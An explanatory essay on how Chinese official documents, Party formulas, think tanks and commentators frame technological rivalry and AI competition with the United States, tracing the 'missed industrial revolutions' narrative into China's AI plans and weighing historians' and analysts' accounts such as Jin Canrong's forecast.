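# How Chinese strategic and historical writing frames technological rivalry and AI competition

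## Who writes Chinese strategy and how to read it

Chinese officials, scholars and military officers write a great deal about technological rivalry, and they often explain it through history, citing the industrial revolutions China missed, the atomic bomb it built under embargo, Mao Zedong's wars and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In the 2020s, many apply these cases to artificial intelligence (AI). They write mainly for other Chinese, above all members of the ruling Communist Party, and follow conventions that a foreign reader can easily miss.

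Chinese and American writers can interpret the same computer chip very differently. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a language model that competed with American ones while apparently using a small fraction of their computing power. DeepSeek had trained it on H800 chips, which the American firm Nvidia had built to a reduced specification so that it could sell them in China under US export controls. The House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a serious national security threat in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the committee's report with Chinese state media. The committee members accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Writers for the website of Xinhua, the state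 news agency, took the same chips as proof that the blockade had failed. They said the United States had tried to "strangle" Chinese industry but had only pushed Chinese firms to innovate.

Both readings suit the people who hold them, since one supports tighter controls and the other supports self-reliance. Liu and Widder also read posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, where engineers cheered DeepSeek but added that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. Quoting Xinhua as "the Chinese view" leaves out what these engineers think.

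### Layers of authority

Documents that China's top leaders approve together outrank any one person's words, even the General Secretary's. The most important is the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years. ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* quotes Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, who called it "the most authoritative public recitation of Party policy on all major matters". A committee drafts the report over about a year and receives several thousand proposed revisions, according to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND. Five-year plans and the decisions of the Central Committee's full meetings, called plenums, go through similar bargaining. Speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, also carry great weight, but a speech can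 be a proposal that his colleagues have yet to accept.

The Party press passes these decisions on, and some of its articles carry more authority than others. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) draws on a ranking by Miller and the analyst Michael Swaine. An editorial in People's Daily represents the Central Committee. Articles signed "commentator" rank below it, followed by essays under pen names such as Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Wang treats Zhong Sheng's pieces as authoritative, if often alarmist, while Swaine came to regard them as prominent but non-authoritative comment at best.

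State think tanks are a step further from power. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has ties to the Ministry of State Security, and its researchers have published a book on why great powers rise. The work of Yuan Peng, who headed CICIR, shows how an official post can affect a person's writing. The historian David Ownby translated several of Yuan's essays on foreign policy and found them elegant. But Ownby told a Washington panel, published by the Center for Strategic Translation as *Understanding China's Establishment*, that he found what Yuan wrote about national security as head of CICIR almost incomprehensible.

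University scholars can write more freely. City Journal's *Parsing China* argues that intellectuals with Party ties but no formal power can be plainer because nobody in China will mistake their opinions for policy. It adds that when dozens of these scholars return to the same theme, their views do amount to a consensus. Some of them also advise ministries or lecture to leaders. The Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, holds study sessions where an outside academic or government expert speaks, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, reads the choice of topics as a sign of the leaders' priorities.

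The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has a similar arrangement. Its Academy of Military Science and National Defense University advise the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Scholars at both institutions write textbooks as well as internal reports.

Commercial commentary is the loudest layer and the least authoritative. It includes Global Times, a mass-market paper owned by People's Daily. In February 2025 its editors published *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation* (2025), mocking Washington's phrase for strict controls on a short list of technologies. Miller says nothing in Global Times is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a business and does not represent its parent. The paper is still useful, though. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such articles reveal domestic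 pressure on the government, but cautioned that the government is allowing that pressure to exist.

### How a Party formula works

A Party formula (*tifa*, 提法) is a fixed phrase that sums up a political judgement or decision. One example is "great changes unseen in a century" (百年未有之大变局), the formula for the current shift in world power. Qian Gang stressed in China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) that the Party never uses such phrases loosely. Officials must repeat them word for word, because the Party regards its wording as scientifically exact. In 2019 a student asked a department head at the Central Party School why it was wrong to say that the Party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". Part of the answer was that this phrase shortened a much longer approved sentence.

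Wang describes a formula's life in two stages. First, leaders, drafting teams and advisers argue in internal papers with restricted circulation. In 1986, for example, a group working on political reform spent two days choosing a phrase to sum up aims it had already agreed on. Once the leaders agree, the Party press publishes the phrase and officials declare their loyalty by repeating it, a custom called *biaotai* (表态). Open opposition has been very rare since the 1990s, so officials who dislike a formula usually leave it out.

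Those omissions can be informative. For years the Party's rule was to put development first. In 2014 Xi began to argue in speeches that security deserved equal weight, trying several phrases for the idea. Collective documents from the next two years still put development first. Then in 2020 a Central Committee plenum adopted the phrase "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Wang found it 40 times in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 times in 2020, and 1,594 times in 2021. Wang infers six years of quiet resistance to Xi's idea. That is plausible, but Xi's wording was still changing, so even loyal officials had no single phrase to repeat. Wang also concedes that nobody could have diagnosed the resistance in 2014, because the gap between Xi's speeches and the collective documents was visible only after the 2020 plenum closed it.

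Only the top leadership can turn a phrase into an official formula. Zhang reports in *China declares branch of 'Xi Jinping Thought' as official party doctrine* that the Party announced "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building" in June 2026 at a meeting under Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders. But the ideas behind a formula can come from lower ranks. Air force theorists were writing about a "world-class air force" by 2013 or 2014. Xi called for a "world-class military" in early 2016, and the phrase entered the Party Congress report the next year. Wang thinks the idea very likely came up from the lower ranks.

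Small edits to official phrases can signal changes in policy. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024) treats the 2022 change from "modern industrial system" to "modernized industrial system" as a sign that the government now meant to drive modernization. The brief also shows that a phrase can stay the same while its meaning changes, which the rule of exact repetition can hide. In 2002, "new industrialization" meant bringing information technology into factories. Twenty years later, it also covered automation and cutting carbon emissions.

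Hardly anyone may contradict a formula in print, so scholars argue over what it means. Nadège Rolland, who studies Chinese strategic thought, told the same Washington panel that she treats Party texts as scripture and establishment scholars as the priests who interpret it. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a good example of the method. Tan, a computer scientist who was also a senior administrator at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, opened a lecture to the national legislature's Standing Committee by praising Xi's attention to AI and placing AI within the "new round" of scientific and industrial revolution that official plans describe. The first paragraph alone would read as flattery, but Tan went on to tell the legislators that general AI had barely started, that unrealistic goals had caused the field's earlier slumps, and that a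 country that wants innovation has to tolerate failure.

Other authors argue through what they leave out. On 2 July 2021, the day after the Party's centenary, the economist Yao Yang of Peking University published a long essay proposing that China adapt Marxism by way of Confucianism. For weeks, Party writers had been discussing how to make Marxism Chinese, but they had left Confucius out. Yao did not mention Xi, and Ownby reads the essay as some sort of resistance.

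### What censorship and translation do to the evidence

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes strict state control of the media, universities and online speech, and a constitution that forbids any challenge to the Party's leadership. Editors also receive specific orders. A leaked order from January 2017 told them to use only Xinhua's copy on relations with the United States and banned unauthorised criticism of Donald Trump. Such leaks are hard to authenticate. If this one was genuine, a foreign researcher who found Chinese newspapers mild about Trump that month was seeing the effect of the order.

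Career incentives also distort the record. A local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a report to superiors is not good unless it mentions the projects they assigned, however much work it describes. Even Party newspapers complain of "false loyalty", meaning officials who repeat the official formula and do nothing. Praise for a policy is therefore weak evidence that the writer believes in it. A reservation is stronger evidence of the writer's views because expressing it may be risky. Much of the frankest advice never becomes public. A vice president of the Central Party School wrote in 2018 that internal publication was the main way its scholars advised leaders. The published record probably makes Chinese strategists look more united than they are.

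Official history needs the same caution. A research arm of the Central Committee has issued detailed chronologies of leaders' lives and many volumes of documents, and the Wilson Center has asked whether historians can trust these sources. The problem is worse when an author draws a lesson about AI from history that the Party has edited.

Some texts are written for foreigners from the start. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is the English account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It mentions a new formula, a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", three times and reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but it includes nothing from Trump about AI. That same day Trump opposed global AI rules at the wider summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as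 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's editors may have left this out because it belonged to a different meeting, but someone who read only their account would think the two leaders agreed. Vocabulary can also mislead readers. *Decoding China* (2025) is a dictionary of international terms that Chinese officials use in a different sense from the one usual at the United Nations.

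Translators and newspapers then filter this writing a second time for English readers. Translators can cover only a small fraction of what is published. Jude Blanchette, who helped run the translation project Interpret: China at CSIS, admitted to the Washington panel that every choice is subjective and that people on all sides dig up single documents to support a story about China. The project looks for texts that are widely cited, give the official line, or make a novel argument. These criteria are sensible, but they leave out most of the routine writing. Newspapers filter more crudely. In December 2016 The Guardian ran a headline about taking Taiwan by force based on one Global Times editorial. To avoid relying on single documents, Rolland reads 50 or 100 papers on a question and looks for recurring themes.

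### Three tests of a text's weight

A reader with only one translation in hand can still check three things.

The first thing to consider is what post the author held at the time of writing. A minister, the head of a state think tank and a retired colonel with a video channel may all use the same phrases, but only some of them are accountable to anyone for what they say.

The place of publication, including the column and the signature, also matters when judging a text's authority. In 2015 Qu Qingshan published an article on the timetable for China's national revival. Qu was well placed to write it, as director of the Central Committee's office for Party history. But the article ran under Qu's own name in Beijing Daily, the paper of the city's Party committee, so Wang reads it as one influential person's opinion.

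The best but slowest way to tell whether an idea has won support beyond its author is to see whether it reappears in later documents, such as a plenum decision or a five-year plan. Counting how often a word appears in a single document does not work. Many foreign analysts noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and concluded that security now outranked other policies. A Central Party School newspaper had warned against this kind of counting in 2012.

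### Dates that Chinese authors take for granted

Chinese authors seldom explain the following events, because their readers learned them at school.

- 1839–42 and 1856–60: the Opium Wars. Britain, with France beside it in the second war, defeats the Qing dynasty and forces it to open ports and give up territory.
- 1861–95: the self-strengthening movement. Qing officials buy and build Western guns, ships and arsenals while leaving the political order largely alone.
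- 1895: Japan, which had begun to industrialise only a generation earlier, wins a war against China and takes Taiwan.
- 1949: the Communist Party wins the civil war, and Mao proclaims the People's Republic.
- 1978: Deng Xiaoping starts the reform period. Bequelin emphasises that Deng made science and technology the driver of agriculture, industry and defence, after a decade in which Mao's campaigns had closed schools and persecuted scientists.
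- 2022: the Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Trump administration kept the controls, as the law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) records, and new curbs were straining relations again in November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). A commentator in the Shanghai publication Xinmin (2025) argued that the ban had accidentally set off innovation by making Chinese firms economise on computing power.

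In late 2026 the United States still leads in AI, but estimates of its lead vary with who measures it and how. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers.

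## How official documents link missed industrial revolutions to AI plans

When Tan told China's legislators in 2018 that AI belonged to a "new round" of scientific and industrial revolution, they would have known the history behind the phrase. In this account, China once led the world in technology, but it missed the industrial revolutions and then lost wars to countries that had been through them. Another revolution is now starting, the argument goes, and this time China can take part from the beginning. Xi Jinping was arguing along these lines by 2013, when he was more interested in 3D printing and big data than in AI. Chinese leaders added AI to the argument later, so much of the urgency in their AI plans predates their interest in it.

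### The official argument

Chinese schools teach the first step, China's former lead in technology, through the "four great inventions": paper, movable type, the compass and gunpowder. Bequelin describes a mural of these inventions that was installed in a Beijing metro station in 1984, as Deng's reforms were getting under way.

*习近平关于科技创新论述摘编*, an official collection of Xi's remarks on science between 2012 and 2015, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Speaking to the Central Committee in November 2013, Xi listed three missed chances. From about 1750 to 1850, Qing rulers closed the country and overrated its strength while the industrial revolution went on elsewhere. For the next hundred years, foreign invasion, corrupt government and constant war left China unable to catch up. Then in the 1960s and 1970s, several East Asian economies took advantage of a new wave of technology while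 China, now under Communist Party rule, was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

The next step in the argument is that weakness invites attack. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary* records the version Chinese schoolchildren learn, "the backward will be beaten" (落后就要挨打). Stalin made the same argument in 1931, when he told Soviet factory managers that those who fall behind get beaten and listed the foreign powers that had beaten Russia. At a Politburo session in September 2013, Xi said that China had repeatedly lost to countries with far smaller economies because its technology was backward. In 2014 he extended the claim to the Roman, Persian, Arab and Ottoman empires, saying they had collapsed partly because they stopped innovating.

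In June 2014 Xi drew advice from the history of missed industrial revolutions by comparing technological competition to sport. A country that enters an existing arena has to play by rules others wrote, but one that helps build a new arena can write the rules itself. The Center for Strategic Translation describes this as getting in at the start. Xi also spoke of recovering the "lost two hundred years". Western countries had industrialised, built cities, modernised farming and adopted information technology in sequence over more than two centuries, and China would have to do all four at once.

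### How the wording changed between 2013 and 2021

The Party uses the phrase "new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation" (新一轮科技革命和产业变革) for a wave of technology it expects to matter as much as steam, electricity or computing did. The Center for Strategic Translation dates the phrase's official adoption to the Politburo session of 30 September 2013. The session took place in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and Xinhua's *Top leaders study at China's Silicon Valley* (2013) noted that it was the Politburo's first group study outside Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work. The state broadcaster CCTV (2013) listed the technologies Xi asked about there, which included 3D printing, cloud computing and quantum communication but not AI.

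In March 2013, before he adopted the fixed phrase, Xi discussed predictions of a "third industrial revolution" and acknowledged that people disagreed about it. By September he was using the phrase and no longer mentioned the disagreement. CCTV's same-day report on his September remarks included the phrase and his statement that the coming revolution and China's search for a new kind of growth formed a "historic intersection", but it left out what he said about lost wars. That part became public in 2016 in the collection of Xi's remarks, whose editors noted that many of the passages were being published for the first time.

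The *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy*, issued by the CPC Central Committee and State Council in May 2016, describes missed technological revolutions as "a major cause" of China's stagnation in modern times. It called for China to become an innovation-oriented country by 2020, rank among the leaders by 2030 and be a world power in science and technology by 2050. It also set targets for research and development spending of 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020 and 2.8 percent in 2030. China narrowly missed the first target, with about 2.4 percent by the official count, but reached the second in 2025, five years early. AI had only a small part in the outline, which included "humanlike machine intelligence" in a list of information technologies alongside virtual reality and microelectronics.

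Eleven days after the outline came out, Xi warned a national conference of scientists that a country slow to respond to change could miss "an entire era" (Xi, 2021, *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology*, official English text). In *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, the China writer Tanner Greer (2024) quotes a blunter line from 2016, that China had "missed technological revolution time and again" and had sunk from a world power to a half-colonised country that others bullied.

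In March 2021 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), part of a speech Xi had given on 28 May 2018. Many foreign readers took it for a new essay. Xi gave the speech soon after the US government barred American firms, in April 2018, from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which brought much of the company to a halt. By then he listed AI first among new technologies and had reduced the history of missed industrial revolutions to a hint that some historic opportunities pass a country by. He gave more space to dependence on foreigners, naming machine tools, high-end chips, basic software and basic algorithms among the weak points. He told the scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging.

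Xi had this worry nine years before the Biden administration's chip controls. In August 2013 he told the science ministry to work hard on technologies where others had China by the throat (卡脖子), the phrase Chinese writers now use for a chokepoint technology. He also expected that China would still be behind in some core fields in 2050 and would need to find an indirect way to compete. The controls did not create the policy of self-reliance, but they made it more urgent and probably won over people who had doubted it.

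### "Great changes unseen in a century"

A second formula, "great changes unseen in a century" (百年未有之大变局), places the technological revolution inside a larger shift. It refers to the relative decline of the West, the rise of China and other developing countries, and the new technologies that may speed up both. Xi used it in an address to Chinese diplomats in December 2017 and again at a foreign policy conference in June 2018. The wording adapts a line from the 1870s about changes unseen in three thousand years, written by Li Hongzhang, the Qing statesman who led the self-strengthening movement. Li was describing a disaster, whereas Xi told the 2018 conference that China was enjoying its best period of development since modern times began.

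That confidence faded over the next four years, though the phrase stayed the same. In his September 2020 *Speech at the Symposium of Scientists*, Xi justified original research partly by citing "rising unilateralism and protectionism", which in Chinese official language usually means the United States. In his October 2022 report to the Party Congress, he listed risks alongside strategic opportunities, told members to prepare for dangerous storms, and warned that outside attempts to suppress and contain China could escalate at any time. The American chip controls came only nine days before the Congress opened, when the report was largely drafted, so the trade war, the pandemic and tension over Taiwan probably explain more of the change than the controls do.

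Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, reports that Xi called technology the "front line and main battlefield" of international competition in a June 2024 address. But in the same speech, translated as Xi (2024), *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference, National Science and Technology Awards Conference*, he also told scientists to persist in open cooperation with other countries. He had made the same two demands in 2013, when he ruled out innovating behind closed doors and said that China should have no illusions about buying core technology.

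### What the AI plans aim for

An AI plan written in this spirit could aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work; diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy; or self-reliance, so that no foreign government can cut off the supply of chips and software. China's public documents contain a good deal about diffusion and self-reliance, and very little about AGI.

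The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 is the clearest attempt to enter the field early. It called for a first-mover advantage in AI and set three deadlines. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The numerical targets for these goals measured the size of the industry. Core AI businesses were to be worth 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, when related industries were to reach 10 trillion. The planners also funded research on brain-inspired computing, but a country could meet all the industry targets by selling products such as cameras and speech recognition.

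On 31 October 2018, the Politburo held a study session on AI, where the computer scientist Gao Wen of Peking University lectured. Xi called AI a strategic technology that would pull others along like the lead goose of a flock, and said that developing it would decide whether China could seize the new round of revolution. This applied the argument about missed industrial revolutions to AI. He asked for China to control core AI technologies and integrate AI into the rest of the economy, but set no numerical targets.

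Official documents occasionally mention AGI. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Politburo meeting called for attention to 通用人工智能 and, in the same sentence, mentioned guarding against risks. The Chinese term can mean AGI in the strong sense or simply general-purpose AI, which already included ChatGPT. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of a state AGI programme.

At the Politburo's next AI session, on 25 April 2025, Xi acknowledged gaps and put self-reliance first. He called for Chinese researchers to master high-end chips and basic software through the "new-type whole-nation system", a form of state mobilisation that goes back to the atomic bomb programme. He also told them to focus on practical applications, and four months later the State Council set targets for doing so. Its AI Plus (人工智能+) opinions of August 2025 cover science, industry, consumption, public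 welfare, government and international cooperation, which includes China's proposals for global AI governance. The use of intelligent devices and AI agents in these areas is to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and by 2035 China should have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The State Council did not define these percentages, so officials will have some freedom to decide when the targets have been met. The percentages measure how widely AI is used, so building AGI would not in itself raise them.

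The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, combines the two aims. In proposals for the plan adopted in October 2025, the Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields where China depends on imports, and for AI Plus to be carried out across the board. In his 2026 speech to the country's scientists, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, Xi describes the five years as the decisive period for becoming a power in science and technology by 2035. He now gives AI a long passage of its own, calling it a historic opportunity that both inspires China and puts pressure on it. He later also calls AI a "double-edged sword" that needs ethical rules and security monitoring.

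Local governments supplied two-thirds of China's public science and technology funding in 2022, Williams reports, and they compete to please Beijing. The city of Hefei runs twelve state-backed venture funds for new technologies. Even Moutai, a distiller controlled by Guizhou province, set up funds to invest in chips and biotechnology. But local officials may all back the same thing. In the 2026 speech, Xi warned regions against chasing whatever is in fashion and duplicating one another's industries, which suggests that they had been doing so. Falling income from property also leaves cities with less to spend.

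In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including certain models, agents and computing clusters, a step that doesn't fit neatly with any of the three aims. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that companies would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, while foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

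These restrictions on China's own exports make sense if its government thinks it has technology to protect, and doesn't worry only about being cut off. In July 2013 Xi quoted a line from the *Daodejing*, that a state should not show its sharpest tools to others, to explain why the West would never sell China its best technology. In 2026 his commerce ministry was applying the same maxim to Chinese technology. The exemption for open-source releases limits the effect of the rules, since Chinese developers win many of their foreign users by giving models away.

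Some in China may still be trying to build AGI. Williams describes Chinese and American laboratories as fierce rivals for it, and DeepSeek's founder has named it as the company's goal. But nobody could tell from the government's published targets whether China was getting closer.

### Did China miss a chance it could have taken?

Historians have argued for seventy years over China's missed industrial revolution. From 1954 the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham published *Science and Civilisation in China*, a multi-volume history which established how much China had invented before Europe did. It also raised the question, now named after him, of why modern science, and then industry, arose in Europe if China had been so far ahead.

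Chinese thinkers had asked similar questions for decades. In 1922, the philosopher Feng Youlan published an essay called *Why China Has No Science*. According to American Affairs' *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture*, Feng's answer was that Chinese thought had taken too little interest in the external world. Xi's explanation, that the Qing shut the country and thought too highly of themselves, also attributes the failure to attitudes, which a determined leadership can change.

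Economic historians have mostly explained China's missed industrial revolution differently. Mark Elvin argued in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) that late imperial China had cheap labour and efficient markets, so merchants had little to gain from expensive labour-saving machines. Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist, proposed in *The Needham Puzzle* (1995) that early inventions came from trial and error by farmers and craftsmen, which favoured a country with many of them. Later inventions required mathematics and controlled experiment, but China's ablest young men were memorising the classics for the civil service examinations. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi delta was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. England then pulled ahead because it had coal close to its workshops, while China's main coalfields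 lay far from the delta, and because its colonies in the Americas supplied goods that took a lot of land to grow, such as cotton.

Historians also dispute when China fell behind. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018) that even China's richest region was clearly behind by 1750, before the steam engine could have made much difference. The historian of science Nathan Sivin doubted the value of asking why something did not happen, and compared Needham's question to asking why your name did not appear on page three of today's newspaper.

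If Pomeranz is right, opening the ports in 1780 would not have overcome the obstacle posed by the location of China's coal. Lin's account fits the official one better, because a government could have changed the examinations, though hardly with the aim of causing an industrial revolution that nobody yet knew was possible. Saying that the Qing "missed" the first industrial revolution implies that they had a clear opportunity to join it. That description better fits the decades after 1860, when Chinese officials could see what steam and steel had done and set out to acquire them.

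The history gives even less support to the claim that a country has to join an industrial revolution at the start. Germany and the United States industrialised after Britain and led the second industrial revolution. Japan began about a century late and still became a great power within forty years. China itself is the best counterexample. In March 2013 Xi told a group of scientists that the country had grown for thirty years mainly by importing the results of the last industrial revolution, at first second-hand and later as they appeared. He wanted to stop because China would otherwise stay stuck in low-value industry, and because foreigners had become unwilling to sell to a competitor. This is a reasonable argument about the present, and it does not depend on what happened to the Qing.

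### Did backward technology lose the wars?

The First Opium War fits the saying well. Britain, whose economy was much smaller than China's, sent iron steamships up China's rivers, and the Chinese forts and junks could do little to stop them.

The war of 1894–95 against Japan, the defeat that did most to convince educated Chinese that their country had to change, fits poorly with the explanation that China fell behind because it missed industrial revolutions. American Affairs reports that by 1890 China had the eighth-largest navy in the world. The Qing fleet was twice the size of Japan's, and Li Hongzhang's northern squadron alone roughly matched the Japanese fleet. The European press expected China to win. But the northern and southern fleets had spent years competing for money, while Japan's ships fought under a single command. At the Battle of the Yalu River, China's two best ironclads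 ran out of ammunition. On land, state arsenals suffered from corruption and bad management, and one took years to produce a rifle that cost more than an imported one.

The essay in American Affairs, a policy journal, urges Americans to care about technology as much as China's leaders do, but its evidence points to the importance of organisation. Japan had rebuilt its army, banks and legal system along with its shipyards. The Chinese reformer Wang Tao had warned that copying guns and ships would fail without the institutions that produced them, in which he included democratic government and individual rights. Official speeches seldom extend the argument to democracy and rights.

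In June 2014, Xi described how the Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, studied Western science with Jesuit missionaries, at one point for two years and five months without a break. In 1708 the court had the missionaries begin a survey of the empire that produced one of the best maps in the world. Officials then locked the map away as a secret, but the missionaries took their data home and published it, so for a long time Europeans knew China's geography better than the Chinese did. Xi's lesson was that knowledge does not help a country unless it is put to use.

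In that story, China had the technology in time but failed to spread it. This is a better argument for AI Plus than the closed-door story, and the problem persists. In the 2026 speech in Tracking People's Daily, Xi complained that China still turns too few of its research results into products.

### Has science become the Party's central aim?

Greer, who also runs the Center for Strategic Translation, thinks foreigners have underestimated how seriously China's leaders take this history. Western economists kept asking why Beijing responded to a property slump and weak consumer spending by building more laboratories and factories. Greer and his co-author Nancy Yu attribute this response to the beliefs that technology is the main source of national power, that it advances in sudden leaps that favor whoever makes them first, and that one of these leaps has just begun. Anyone who holds all three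 beliefs will consider missing the next industrial revolution worse than a housing crash.

Greer and Yu's main evidence was the premier's annual work report of March 2024. Expanding domestic demand had topped the list of economic tasks in 2023, but in 2024 it fell to third, behind modernising industry and strengthening science and education. They concluded that the state's central task was now to build an industrial and scientific system able to push the technological frontier.

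The order had changed by the work report of March 2025, which put domestic demand back at the top as American tariffs rose and prices in China fell. That weakens any argument based on one year's list. The proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan are better evidence, since they look further ahead and the whole Central Committee approved them. They put industry first, science second and the domestic market third, the order Greer noticed. Greer's reading therefore holds up as an account of long-term priorities, though a weak economy can push science down the list in any given year. Security is another candidate for the Party's central concern. Wang traced a six-year campaign to give security the same weight as development, which ended with a formula that makes technology serve both.

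Greer and Williams disagree about how central AI is to the plan. Greer insisted in 2024 that Xi gave AI no special place among fields such as materials science, genetics and quantum computing. A year later, Williams described it as the main technology in Xi's programme. They differ partly because they wrote at different times. Judging by the 2026 speech, Williams is now closer to the truth, although the speech still includes chips, quantum technology and the deep sea.

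Greer calls the strategy a gamble, because the revolution may not come or China may not lead it, and cites the Soviet bloc's failed investments in computing as a warning. One reader of the essay objected that the bet is better than Greer suggests, because China will be better off ahead in technology than behind even if no revolution comes. Another commenter replied that the Eastern European governments had borrowed heavily to pay for their new industries, and that the debt ruined them. On that view, the result depends less on whether AI meets expectations than on how much China spends in the meantime.

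In 2024, Greer doubted that AI would amount to an industrial revolution unless it unlocked advances in more basic fields such as energy and materials. The AI Plus opinions list science first, ahead of industry, which suggests that Chinese planners had a similar thought.

Greer adds that if China's leaders do believe the story, they need time. China cannot achieve technological dominance by 2027, the year some American analysts give for a possible war, and the plan works best if China remains at peace until it does. This is a sensible inference from the Party's writing about science, but it assumes that Xi would delay a conflict to protect scientific research, and his speeches to scientists are weak evidence of that.

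## Two Chinese accounts of why great powers rise

Xi Jinping often says that a new industrial revolution could lift China, but he has said much less about how the earlier ones lifted Britain and the United States. Chinese scholars and analysts have tried to explain those earlier rises, and two of their texts are worth reading closely because the writers make definite claims. In 2019 the political scientist Jin Canrong predicted where China would stand within ten years. In 2021 researchers at CICIR, the think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, published what they called general laws of the rise of great powers.

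### Jin Canrong and the fourth industrial revolution

Jin teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, consults for ministries and is well known for loudly championing Chinese foreign policy. In spring 2019 two state think tanks asked him and other prominent academics to explain the formula "great changes unseen in a century". The Center for Strategic Translation translated his answer into English as *The Uncertainty of the International Situation and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*.

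Jin counted three industrial revolutions, based on steam, electricity and the computer. He wrote that the British made the first and the Americans the other two, and that these two countries therefore came to lead world politics and the world economy, including the language people used, the financial system and the technical standards of each industry. He saw a fourth revolution on its way, the first in 500 years in which East and West would both take part, and thought this might be the real basis for Xi's talk of great changes.

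Jin was less sure what the fourth revolution consisted of. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had argued in 2018 that it had already arrived, as an "internet of things" running on 5G networks. If so, Jin wrote, China was ahead, because Huawei had the best 5G technology and Chinese carriers had invested the most. But he reported that most scientists regarded these networks as a late phase of the computer revolution and expected the fourth revolution to come from five other fields: new materials, genetic engineering, AI, quantum engineering and new energy. By new materials he mainly meant graphene, a form of carbon that he expected to replace silicon in chips.

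Jin then sorted countries into four echelons. The United States was in the first, and China shared the second with Europe and Japan. South Korea, Russia and India made up the third, able to compete in a few chosen fields, while most other countries were in the fourth and had no way to compete. Jin predicted that within ten years China would "very likely" pull ahead of Europe and Japan, leaving a contest between China and the United States. He called this an opportunity for China and an enormous challenge for America. Even so, he recommended a concert of great powers like the one European governments set up after the Napoleonic Wars, and he wanted China to propose it.

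### The forecast in 2026

Jin's ten-year prediction runs until 2029, but it already holds for AI. American and Chinese developers are well ahead of European and Japanese ones, and the debate is over how many months separate the two leaders. In new energy, China has done better than Jin predicted. It makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels and most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, so the United States is trying to catch up. His prediction is harder to judge for quantum engineering and genetics, because European laboratories are still strong in both and Jin did not say how he would measure a country's rank.

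Jin wrongly expected graphene to replace silicon, which chipmakers still use in 2026, so he left the machinery for making silicon chips off his list. That machinery became one of China's worst chokepoints. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Japanese firms supply many of the specialised chemicals and wafers. Europe and Japan, which Jin expected China to leave behind, therefore control equipment and materials that both China and the United States need.

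Jin also predicted that American protectionism would outlast Donald Trump, and the Biden administration did keep most of Trump's tariffs on China. Jin's forecasting record is good overall, though his main forecast was fairly safe because China already had the world's second-largest economy and research budget by 2019. His bolder claim was that Chinese participation would weaken the West's hold on the rules, but he did not say when this would happen.

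### Who took part in the first three

The claim about 500 years depends on where Jin draws the line between East and West. His examples of the West's ageing populations are Japan, South Korea, Russia and Europe. If Japan counts as Western, the East did miss the earlier revolutions, but only because Jin's grouping leaves out the Asian country that took part in them.

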